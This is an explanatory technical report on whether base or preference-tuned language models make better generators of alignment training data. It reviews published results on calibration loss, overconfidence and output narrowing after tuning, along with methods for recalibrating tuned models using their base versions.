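# Base or tuned: which language model should generate alignment data?

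## What is alignment data, and which models can write it?

Alignment data is the text that developers use to shape a language model's values and conduct, as opposed to its knowledge or its skill at tasks like mathematics. It includes example conversations, pairs of answers with the better one marked, and documents about how an AI system should behave. At first, people wrote nearly all of it. Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this changed when models as good as GPT-4 arrived. Earlier models were too unreliable to write or judge training data, but within a year or two models were producing better answers than most human writers could supply at scale.

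Suppose a team needs ten thousand ethical dilemmas, each with a good answer, to train its next model. It could generate them with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with a finished assistant of the kind people chat with, or with a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) from somewhere between the two. The assistant will follow instructions, but its dilemmas may be minor variations on a few hundred, and its answers may be overconfident. The base model should produce more variety, but it is much harder to direct, and a fair amount of its output will be unusable.

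Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has used both tuned and base models to generate alignment data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a "difficult advice" dataset of about 3 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), in which a user brings an ethical dilemma to Claude and Claude gives advice. A tuned model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote both the dilemmas and the answers. For a separate dataset, of fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, the same team started with a base model.

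### The training stages

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage leaves a checkpoint that could serve as a generator, the model that writes the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The public record is unusually full because it includes the data and the intermediate checkpoints. The amounts below are for the smaller "Think" model, which has 7 billion parameters.

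| Stage | Data in Olmo 3 | What a team can ask of the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens | Continue a document |
| Midtraining, then long-context training | 100 billion tokens, then 50 billion | Continue a document, including one laid out as questions and answers |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | About 2.3 million prompts with answers | Carry out an instruction |
| Preference tuning | About 200,000 pairs of answers | Carry out an instruction in the way raters prefer |
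| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | About 100,000 prompts | The same, with more reliable reasoning and closer attention to constraints |

In pretraining the model learns to predict the next token of a very large corpus. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

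where $D$ is the corpus and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token after all the earlier ones. The loss is lowest when these probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If three in ten texts that open a certain way go on with "but", the best prediction for "but" is 30%. Much of the case for base models as generators rests on this, since nothing in the objective pushes the model to write a typical continuation more often than it really occurs. The same objective explains why base models are awkward to use. Matching the statistics of text is a different goal from doing what a user wants, a gap that Chaudhari and colleagues call "objective mismatch".

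Midtraining continues training with the same kind of loss on a smaller, more selective body of text. The word is recent and has no standard meaning. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with specialised material such as code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in their midtraining mix, and they released Olmo 3 Base after that stage. During midtraining, the 7-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8. A "base model" in a current release may therefore have already seen many instructions. A team that wants a model without them needs the pretraining checkpoint, if the developer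 has published it, and even that model's web data probably includes some chatbot transcripts.

SFT keeps the next-token loss but applies it to example answers, so the model learns by imitation. Other tuned models wrote most of those answers for Olmo 3 Think. QwQ-32B wrote much of the mathematics, code and precise instruction-following data, and DeepSeek R1 wrote answers for chat and safety. An SFT checkpoint has had no preference tuning itself, but it may well have picked up habits from preference-tuned models whose answers it was trained on.

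Preference tuning uses comparisons between answers to train a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that the probability of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for diverging from a reference model, which is normally the SFT checkpoint. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Olmo 3 uses, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

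The last stage replaces the rater with a program. A mathematics answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and code gets its reward by passing tests. In practice this stage overlaps with preference tuning, because Ettinger and colleagues also include ordinary chat prompts and have a language model judge the replies.

People outside the laboratories often have fewer checkpoints to choose from. Alibaba, for example, has not released a base version of Qwen 3 32B, the main rival to Olmo 3 at its size.

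### Getting work out of a base model

A team can instruct an SFT or preference-tuned model to write the data, but with a base model, the team has to write the beginning of a document whose natural continuation is that data.

In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) print the prompts they gave to both kinds of model for one task, inventing school mathematics problems. The tuned model gets a request for a problem, a description of the level, a format to follow, three examples and an instruction to start with the question. The base model gets a sentence introducing a few examples of such problems, then three problems, each between a start line and an end line. The prompt ends with another start line, so the most likely continuation is a fourth problem.

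The base-model prompt for Anthropic's stories is more elaborate. It opens as a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude thinks and behaves, and includes that whole specification. Next comes a note that Anthropic, after training Claude on the specification, asked it to write fiction about superintelligent AI, and that one of those stories, with its length in words, appears below. The prompt ends with a title. The base model then predicts the story a well-trained Claude would write, so the frame narrows the output before the first word. For the ten thousand dilemmas, a team might write a prompt that looks like an advice column's archive, include three letters with thoughtful replies, and stop after the heading of the fourth letter. If the three letters are all about money, most of the new ones probably will be too.

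A base model can play the assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, a method that needs only a fixed preamble and as few as three example exchanges. One version, reprinted in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024), has no examples. It begins by describing the text as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, gives some rules about honesty and safety, puts the user's question after "Query" and leaves the space after "Answer" empty. The results are respectable for a single question. But *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that base models under URIAL mostly perform worse than their tuned counterparts, and that they get worse as a conversation goes on. GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second. These results are from 2024, and base models with instructions in their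 midtraining may do better.

### The kinds of data and the jobs in making them

The form of alignment data depends on the training stage. SFT needs prompts with answers. Preference tuning needs prompts with two or more answers and a label for the best one. Reinforcement learning needs prompts and a way to score the model's responses. Documents (essays, news stories, fiction, discussions of a model's principles) look like pretraining text, and a developer can add them in midtraining or in a separate step that Anthropic calls synthetic document fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues value documents because they can explain a principle at length, or narrate a character's reasons, without the back-and-forth of a chat.

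Alignment datasets vary greatly in size. Stanford's Alpaca, an early set of model-written instructions from 2023, has 52,000 prompts and, by Lambert's estimate, about 10 million tokens. The reasoning dataset OpenThoughts 3 has about 10 billion tokens. Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, total over 300 million tokens.

Making any of this data involves several separate jobs. For the difficult-advice dataset, a model first reads the constitution and lists principles relevant to the problem at hand. It proposes types of prompt for each principle, then a scenario for each type, and then writes the actual messages. It revises those messages to remove tics, such as users who introduce themselves by name. Next it drafts an answer under an extra instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, a fresh copy of the model is given the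 relevant passage of the constitution and rewrites the answer.

Writing prompts, answering them and rewriting text make different demands on a model. Prompts mainly need to be varied, and a slightly clumsy one does little harm because real users write clumsily. Mistakes in answers do more harm because the next model will imitate the answers directly. Rewriting means following an instruction to change a text to fit a standard, which base models are poorly suited to do. Zhu and colleagues build their method on this difference, using a base model to draft each item and a tuned model to correct it without changing its theme.

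Labelling preferences requires judgement, so a generator's calibration matters more here than its imagination. If a labeller is always certain, the model trained on its labels will learn firm preferences even from close calls. Some pipelines avoid this judgement. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model would generally reason better. That assumption is reasonable for mathematics but less clearly so for ethics, where a small model's answer may be cruder without being wrong. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

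### Calibration, diversity, coverage and quality

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The confidence can be the probability that the model assigns to its answer, or a figure that it writes out in words, and the two need not agree. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts $N$ answers into groups of similar confidence and computes

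$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}(b)-\mathrm{confidence}(b)\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. Take a model that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. Its ECE is half of 0.20 plus half of zero, or 0.10. A low score does not make a model useful. One that gets half its answers right and reports 50% confidence in every one of them has an ECE of zero.

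Diversity is how much the items in a dataset differ from one another. Zhu and colleagues measure it by turning each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and averaging the cosine similarity of every pair. A lower average means a more diverse dataset, but the measure can mislead. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o to write mathematics problems in the voices of different personas, average similarity fell from 0.427 to 0.308, but they attribute the drop mostly to flavour text around the problems rather than the problems themselves.

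Coverage is how much of the wanted range appears at all. If the range has known parts, an evaluator can count them, as Zhu and colleagues do when they check how many of twenty newsgroups appear among 500 invented messages. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses 22 tasks that each have many right answers, which a program can recognise. Sorensen and colleagues draw 100 outputs per task and report how many are valid, what share of the valid ones are unique, and the "yield", which is the number of distinct valid outputs. A model with 60 valid outputs, 50 of them distinct, has a higher yield than a model with 90 valid outputs, 30 of them distinct, and is the better source of data if someone can filter out the failures. No program can do that filtering for ethical dilemmas, and two versions of one dilemma with different names would count as distinct, because Sorensen and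 colleagues remove only exact duplicates.

Quality is the hardest to measure. In one test, Zhu and colleagues mix one synthetic item with three written by people, tell a strong model that one of the four is of low quality, and record how often it fails to pick the synthetic item. Random guessing would give a score of 75%. Some generators score well above that because real data contain odd items, and the judge tends to pick those over a smooth, typical imitation. The test therefore partly rewards the narrowness that a diversity score penalises. It also doesn't measure whether ethical advice is good, so for alignment data a judge usually compares the answer with a written standard, or the developer trains a model on the data and tests that model.

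### Right answers and right frequencies

Calibration and coverage both concern a model's probabilities. They are nearly the same property in a base model, because the same next-token probabilities express the model's uncertainty and determine how often each output appears. But a spread of probability means different things for different prompts. A question about the year of a treaty has one right answer, so if a model divides its probability between two years, the split reflects its ignorance. When the prompt requests an ethical dilemma, there are thousands of good answers, and the spread should reflect their variety.

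A model could correctly state that a fair coin lands heads half the time and still write "heads" nineteen times out of twenty when asked to toss one. It could also reproduce the spread of opinion in a national survey while being wildly overconfident about dates. A good ECE on factual questions is therefore very weak evidence that the team's ten thousand dilemmas will be varied.

Sorensen and colleagues use the term distributional alignment for producing outputs at the right frequencies. They distinguish it from coverage because it requires a target distribution for comparison. For random numbers, the target is simply an equal share for each number. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) ask a model for a whole number from 0 to 10, collect 1,500 replies, and use a chi-squared statistic to measure how far the counts are from equal. Ethical dilemmas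 have no agreed target, so a team would have to choose one, perhaps the mix of problems that its users bring.

### Where the worry began

Doubts that tuned models can produce varied text go back at least to Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by the pseudonymous researcher janus. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with a tuned relative, text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model produced almost the same non-committal paragraph each time, often with more than 99% probability on a single token. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci chose fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42. janus took the name "mode collapse" from a failure in an older type of generative network, where the outputs cluster around a few typical cases.

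The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* blamed RLHF. According to a correction now at the top of the post, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with the same human feedback data but used some other method instead of RLHF. A later post, *rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, also argued against singling out RLHF. The observations still held, but it was again unclear which part of tuning had caused them. In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 included two plots showing that the model's confidence tracked its accuracy closely after pretraining but much less closely after post-training.

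## Does preference tuning make a model less calibrated?

Preference tuning usually makes a model less calibrated if confidence means the probability that the model gives to its own answer. When the model instead states its confidence in words, tuning sometimes improves calibration. Some of the disagreement between published results comes from comparing one kind of confidence with the other.

The best-known evidence, though now dated, comes from the calibration plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, both before and after post-training. It sorted the probabilities the model gave to the answers A, B, C and D into bins and plotted how often the answers in each bin were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained model, which is nearly perfect, and 0.074 after post-training.

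That is a tenfold increase, but the average gap is still only about seven percentage points, and several results below are much worse. RLHF also greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so a model can become more truthful and less calibrated at the same time. The two plots don't show which part of post-training made calibration worse. They also cover an easy case, since each answer is a single letter, while alignment data consists of sentences.

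### Calibration when the answer is a sentence

A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each string has its own probability, and no single one measures the model's confidence that the answer is Paris. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore group answers by meaning. They show the model five worked examples and a question, then sample 50 answers. For mathematics, a program extracts the final answer from each. For trivia, a second language model shortens each answer and groups those that mean the same thing.

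Write $B(x,z)$ for the group that answer $z$ to question $x$ falls into. The model's probability for group $k$ is the sum over all the strings in it:

$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z\,:\,B(x,z)=k} p_\theta(z\mid x)$$

Let $k^*$ be the group with the largest total. Its share $\pi_x(k^*)$ is the model's semantic confidence, and the model is semantically calibrated if, for every level of confidence $c$,

$$\Pr\bigl(k^* \text{ is the right answer}\;\big|\;\pi_x(k^*)=c\bigr)=c$$

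If 35 of the 50 samples are equivalent to "Paris", the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. If the model is calibrated, then across all questions where the largest group of equivalent answers has 70% of the samples, that group is right 70% of the time.

Pretraining only ever scores single tokens, so it is not obvious why a base model should have this property. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues offer runs through the training loss. Suppose that on questions where the top group has 70% of the probability, it is right only 60% of the time. There is then an easy way to lower the loss, which is to shift probability away from every string in the top group:

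$$\tilde p(z\mid x)\;\propto\;p_\theta(z\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(\tau(c)\cdot\mathbf{1}[B(x,z)=k^*]\bigr)$$

Here $\tau$ is a correction that depends only on the confidence $c$. Setting $\tau(0.7)$ to about −0.44 multiplies the top group's weight by 0.64, and after rescaling its share falls from 70% to 60%. The relative odds of different wordings within a group stay the same. The average loss on these questions drops by

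$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023$$

per question. A model that training has pushed hard towards a low loss should already have collected a gain as simple as this one, and a model with no such gains left is calibrated.

Only part of this argument is proved. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over the groups exactly when no correction of this form would lower its loss, and they extend the result to models that are only close to calibrated. It is still an assumption that pretraining uses up every easily learned gain. An earlier theorem about simpler networks partly supports it, and it is a fairly weak assumption because it does not require the model to be the best possible overall.

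Another gap is that a model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to adjust its first token, so it needs some estimate of which answer it will give. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available throughout the answer, a small extra circuit can make the correction. This shows that a network could represent the correction, but it is conjecture that training actually finds it.

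Three predictions follow. Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. Preference tuning and other reinforcement learning can break this calibration because they optimise something other than the next-token loss. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before the answer, can also break it, because at the first token of its response to a hard problem the model has no good estimate of its final answer.

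Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments, on base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two datasets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than weaker ones. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident.

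With chain of thought, base models became underconfident on mathematics. Their most common final answer was almost always right, but it was only slightly more common than the runner-up. That is acceptable for a team that samples several solutions and keeps the most common answer. Tuned models with chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder set.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly. For five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's answers from a GSM8K question alone. The model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution well. The add-on did badly mainly when the model used chain of thought.

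The theory applies only to kinds of questions that pretraining covers well. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, because what people write about those questions is often wrong. The questions in all four datasets also have right answers, whereas the ethical dilemmas in an alignment dataset usually have no answer key, so "calibrated" has no clear meaning for them.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning

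SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so the theory gives no reason to expect SFT itself to break calibration. Results from one line of Mistral models are consistent with this. The base model and the SFT-only version were both better calibrated than the version trained with DPO after SFT, which was clearly miscalibrated.

It is easy to see why rewards push the other way. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, one with a 70% chance of being right and the other with 30%, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. Sampling them in those proportions earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 on average. Always giving the likelier answer earns 0.70. Training for reward therefore favours a model that gives one answer every time, and the penalty for leaving the reference model only slows this down. (The theory does not say that a preference-tuned model must end up miscalibrated, only that nothing in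 its objective prevents it.)

However, SFT may not be harmless. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of OLMo 2, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute, on TriviaQA after each training stage. ECE was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after the final reinforcement learning stage. All three checkpoints were worse calibrated than the base model, so most of the damage may have happened by the end of SFT.

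The two results use different measures. Tan and colleagues average the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, so a model that has learned one fixed way of phrasing answers will look more confident even if its knowledge hasn't changed. Grouping answers by meaning removes that effect. But SFT may also cause real overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues note that image classifiers become overconfident when developers keep training them after the loss on new data starts to rise, and several passes over a small SFT dataset could do the same to a language model. On present evidence, preference tuning causes overconfidence more reliably, and SFT can contribute depending on how it is done.

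### Reward models that favour confident answers

Preference tuning can also make a model overconfident through the reward model. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models in which one answer of each pair is known to be better. They appended a made-up confidence score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair.

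A language model trained against such a reward model can raise its reward by claiming to be sure. Leng and colleagues asked models for confidence scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. SFT models gave a wide spread of scores, while nearly all the scores from versions trained with DPO or PPO (the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF) fell in the top bins.

The calibration results are more mixed. Ordinary PPO lowered ECE on four of six datasets when Llama 3 8B answered directly, partly because accuracy rose on those datasets. But the prompts in that run did not ask for confidence scores, so the reward model had few to reward. In a second run with the same reward model, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask for them, and ECE ended up above the SFT model's on five of the six datasets. The second run is the better test of the explanation, and its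 results support it.

Leng and colleagues then corrected the bias in two ways. One was to retrain the reward model so that it favoured high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other was to leave the reward model alone, score each answer with its confidence statement removed, and adjust the result:

$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

where $\hat r$ is the score without the statement, $\bar r$ a running average of such scores, $s$ the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and $w$ a weight, set to 2. High confidence now pays on answers that are better than average and costs on the rest. On CommonsenseQA this took ECE from 0.173 under ordinary PPO to 0.046, with slightly higher accuracy.

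The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the correction only lowered the model's overall confidence to match its accuracy. The model was no better at telling which of its answers were wrong. AUC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.58 both before and after the correction, where 0.5 is pure guessing. A labeller like that would have a good ECE but be of little help in identifying close calls in a preference dataset.

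### Confidence in probabilities and in words

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (August 2026), Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe measured both kinds of confidence in three base models and their instruction-tuned versions on three multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they took the probabilities of the candidate answers, then asked the model for the chance that its choice was right. Tuning raised both kinds of confidence in all nine comparisons. The table gives ECE in percentage points before and after tuning.

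| Model | Confidence taken from | ARC-Easy | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Probabilities | 6.9 → 11.3 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 1.6 → 12.7 |
| | Words | 35.3 → 22.8 | 40.8 → 29.8 | 59.1 → 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Probabilities | 8.4 → 10.2 | 1.2 → 22.3 | 5.1 → 15.2 |
| | Words | 10.8 → 11.9 | 36.6 → 35.4 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | 8.0 → 8.5 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 7.7 → 11.5 |
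| | Words | 33.0 → 8.5 | 16.6 → 23.7 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

The models' probabilities became less calibrated in every case, as measured by ECE. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU hardly changed (71.8% before tuning, 71.7% after), but its ECE rose from 4.4 to 21.3 points. Proskurina and colleagues compared models only before and after the whole tuning process, so their results cannot separate the effect of SFT from that of preference tuning.

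After tuning, ECE for stated confidence fell in six comparisons and rose in three. But ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If 70% of a model's answers are right, reporting 50% confidence in them gives the same ECE as reporting 90%. This matters because the base models in this study were often underconfident. Llama's base model got 82.2% of the ARC-Easy questions right but reported 49.2% confidence on average. After tuning, its accuracy was the same and its average confidence was 90.4%, which happens to be closer to that accuracy.

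The tuned Llama's reported confidence stayed between 90% and 92% on all three benchmarks, while its accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. It therefore looks well calibrated on ARC-Easy, the easiest set, and badly overconfident on MMLU. Because its confidence barely changed with its accuracy, the improvement on ARC-Easy is weak evidence of better calibration.

Older evidence favours stated confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reported that the confidence chat models tuned with RLHF stated in words was often better calibrated than their probabilities. Tan and colleagues later ran that paper's prompt on three tuned models and five datasets, and stated confidence had a lower ECE than the average token probability in 13 of the 15 cases. During OLMo 2's post-training, the error in the probabilities grew while the error in stated confidence fell from 0.300 after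 SFT to 0.227 after DPO and 0.205 at the end.

In Proskurina and colleagues' 18 measurements, stated confidence never had the lower ECE. Their results probably conflict with Tan and colleagues' because the two studies used different baselines. Proskurina and colleagues compared stated confidence with probabilities over a fixed list of options, which are a good measure. Tan and colleagues mostly compared it with average token probability in free answers, which mixes confidence in the facts with confidence in the wording. Stated confidence beat that baseline but still had an average ECE of 0.29, too high for most uses. Tuning does teach a model to answer the question "how sure are you?", which base models handle poorly, but the numbers it gives are rough. Even a model that states its confidence accurately may not produce outputs at the rates it states.

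The other contrary evidence is weak. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found no consistent change in calibration when models that handle images were fine-tuned, but that result concerns fine-tuning in general rather than preference tuning in particular.

### Using the base model to correct the tuned one

If a base model's probabilities are better calibrated, it could serve as a check on its own tuned version. In the simpler of the two methods that Tan and colleagues propose, the tuned model writes an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, and the base model then reads it and supplies the confidence:

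$$c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This requires no labels for whether answers are right or wrong. On TriviaQA, it cut ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.212 to 0.027 for OLMo 2 7B. Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, ECE fell by 56% on average. It was still around 0.3 on SQuAD for Llama and Qwen, so base models can't be relied on to assess every kind of answer.

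The second method avoids running the base model each time. A language model's last layer produces a list of numbers for each position, called a hidden state. An output layer then turns the hidden state into token probabilities. Tan and colleagues train a single linear map from the tuned model's hidden states to the base model's, then apply the base model's output layer to the result. This works almost as well as the full method, with an average ECE of 0.186 compared with 0.164 for the full method and 0.370 for the uncorrected models. They conclude that post-training does not entirely erase the calibration information, since a linear map can recover it from the tuned model's hidden states.

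Part of the gain is, again, just a lower level of confidence. This shows up in the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, which also rewards a model for separating right answers from wrong ones. A standard alternative is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one number $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

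A $\tau$ above 1 makes every answer less confident and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. For Llama on TriviaQA, temperature scaling fitted on labelled answers gave a Brier score of 0.170, and the base model's confidence gave 0.172, so the base model contributed only the right overall level of confidence. On MMLU, temperature scaling gave 0.202 and the base model's confidence gave 0.147, at similar ECE, so the base model was better at telling right answers from wrong.

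*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model to choose the temperature, again without labels. An earlier paper, *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), did this using only the questions on which the base and tuned models give the same answer. It left out questions where tuning had changed the answer because the base model gives the new answer a low probability, and matching that probability would make the tuned model underconfident about things it has learned.

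Luo and colleagues read off the probabilities of the answer options at every layer of both models. When the models agree, their layers stay close together and the tuned model is simply more confident at the end. When they disagree, the readings split sharply at one intermediate layer. The method therefore fits its temperature to both the base model's final probabilities and the way the strength of the base model's decision is spread over the layers from the split onwards. It gives the second target more weight, and the first less, on questions where the models diverge more sharply. On MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B, the method cut ECE from 10.8% to 2.9%, compared with 7.8% for the earlier method and 1.5% for a temperature fitted on labelled answers. Matching the base model's final probabilities alone only lowered it to 10.3%.

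A single temperature can remove most of the error, which suggests that, within one benchmark, tuning mostly exaggerates the model's confidence and leaves much of the underlying information in place. But the exaggeration differs between subjects. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another. Tan and colleagues found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, using a temperature fitted on one question set for another raised ECE by 0.089 on average. Their linear map did about as well on new sets as on the one it was trained on.

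These methods have two practical limits for a team that generates data. They need the base model's weights, which rules out most commercial models, and they don't change the generated text. If a tuned model writes "this is certainly the right thing to do" in an answer about a hard dilemma, a corrected confidence score can help the team decide whether to keep the answer, but if the team keeps it, that sentence goes into the training set unchanged.

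## Does preference tuning narrow what a model writes?

In most direct comparisons, a preference-tuned model produces a smaller range of outputs than the base or SFT model it came from. How much this matters depends on what the outputs should match. On some tasks, tuned models vary too much.

West and Potts make one of the cleanest comparisons because they keep the base model fixed. They compare Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions. Three follow the open Tulu 3 recipe, one through SFT, one through DPO, and one through reinforcement learning. The fourth is Meta's Llama-Instruct, which combines SFT and DPO with rejection sampling (generating several answers and training on the best).

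### Random numbers and games

When asked for a whole number from 0 to 10, the base models gave a fairly even spread. All the tuned models favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. Measured by chi-squared, the tuned models were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so tuning probably exaggerated an existing bias. Every 70B model, including the base model, gave a less even spread than its 8B counterpart.

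The exception came when West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row. Three of the four tuned 70B models then spread their choices more evenly across the numbers than the base model did, because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers include about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. Sequences without repeats were the most common kind for every tuned model, while the base models' sequences looked much more like random ones. Avoiding repeats makes a model a poor source of random numbers, but it may help a team that asks for ten different dilemmas in one reply.

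The games penalise predictability. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and played the move that beat the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the model's most likely hiding place. The net score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 in the first game and about 71 in the second.

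| 70B models | Base | Tulu SFT | Tulu DPO | Tulu full | Llama-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, chi-squared (lower is more even) | 29.2 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 43.6 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, net score | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 | −50.1 |
| Hide-and-seek, net score | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in both games at both sizes. In rock-paper-scissors, the tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often are. The base models showed no such consistent pattern. In hide-and-seek, about half of the full Tulu recipe's drop came from SFT, so preference tuning isn't the only cause.

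### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Tuned models may be unable to produce any specified mix of outputs, such as 70% everyday dilemmas and 30% unusual ones. That would be more worrying than poor random numbers, which a team can get from a short program instead. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this on GPT-4o with simple targets. They told the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then called it 200 times. It answered A every time, and when they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. When the target was an even split between 1 and 5 with nothing in between, it always answered 1, which satisfied the exclusion but not the split. On each of the six targets that called for a mix, one answer made up more than 94% of the replies.

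The usual remedy for repetitive output is a higher temperature, but here it can't work. If the model's raw scores for two answers differ by $g$, then at temperature $T$ their probabilities have the ratio

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B}=e^{g/T}$$

For the 70/30 target, $g$ was 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B at the normal temperature of 1. A 70/30 split would take a temperature of $14.75/\ln(7/3)$, or about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at that temperature B would still appear only once in about 1,600 calls. No temperature can produce an even split from unequal scores. Higher temperatures also make tokens that aren't valid answers more likely. West and Potts saw this when they raised the temperature of the tuned 8B models until their next-token distributions were at least as spread out as the base model's. The numbers were still less even than the base model's,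 because much of the added probability went to invalid outputs.

The gap in scores was 6.5 before Jang and colleagues added the instruction about percentages. The instruction more than doubled the gap, as though "70%" had marked A as the correct answer.

Yet GPT-4o could describe the same distributions almost perfectly. Jang and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Over five targets, the average distance was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per call, and 0.03 when it listed twenty draws in one reply or stated the probabilities. Separate calls produced nearly the same items in nearly the same order, so the model was composing lists with the right proportions rather than drawing at random.

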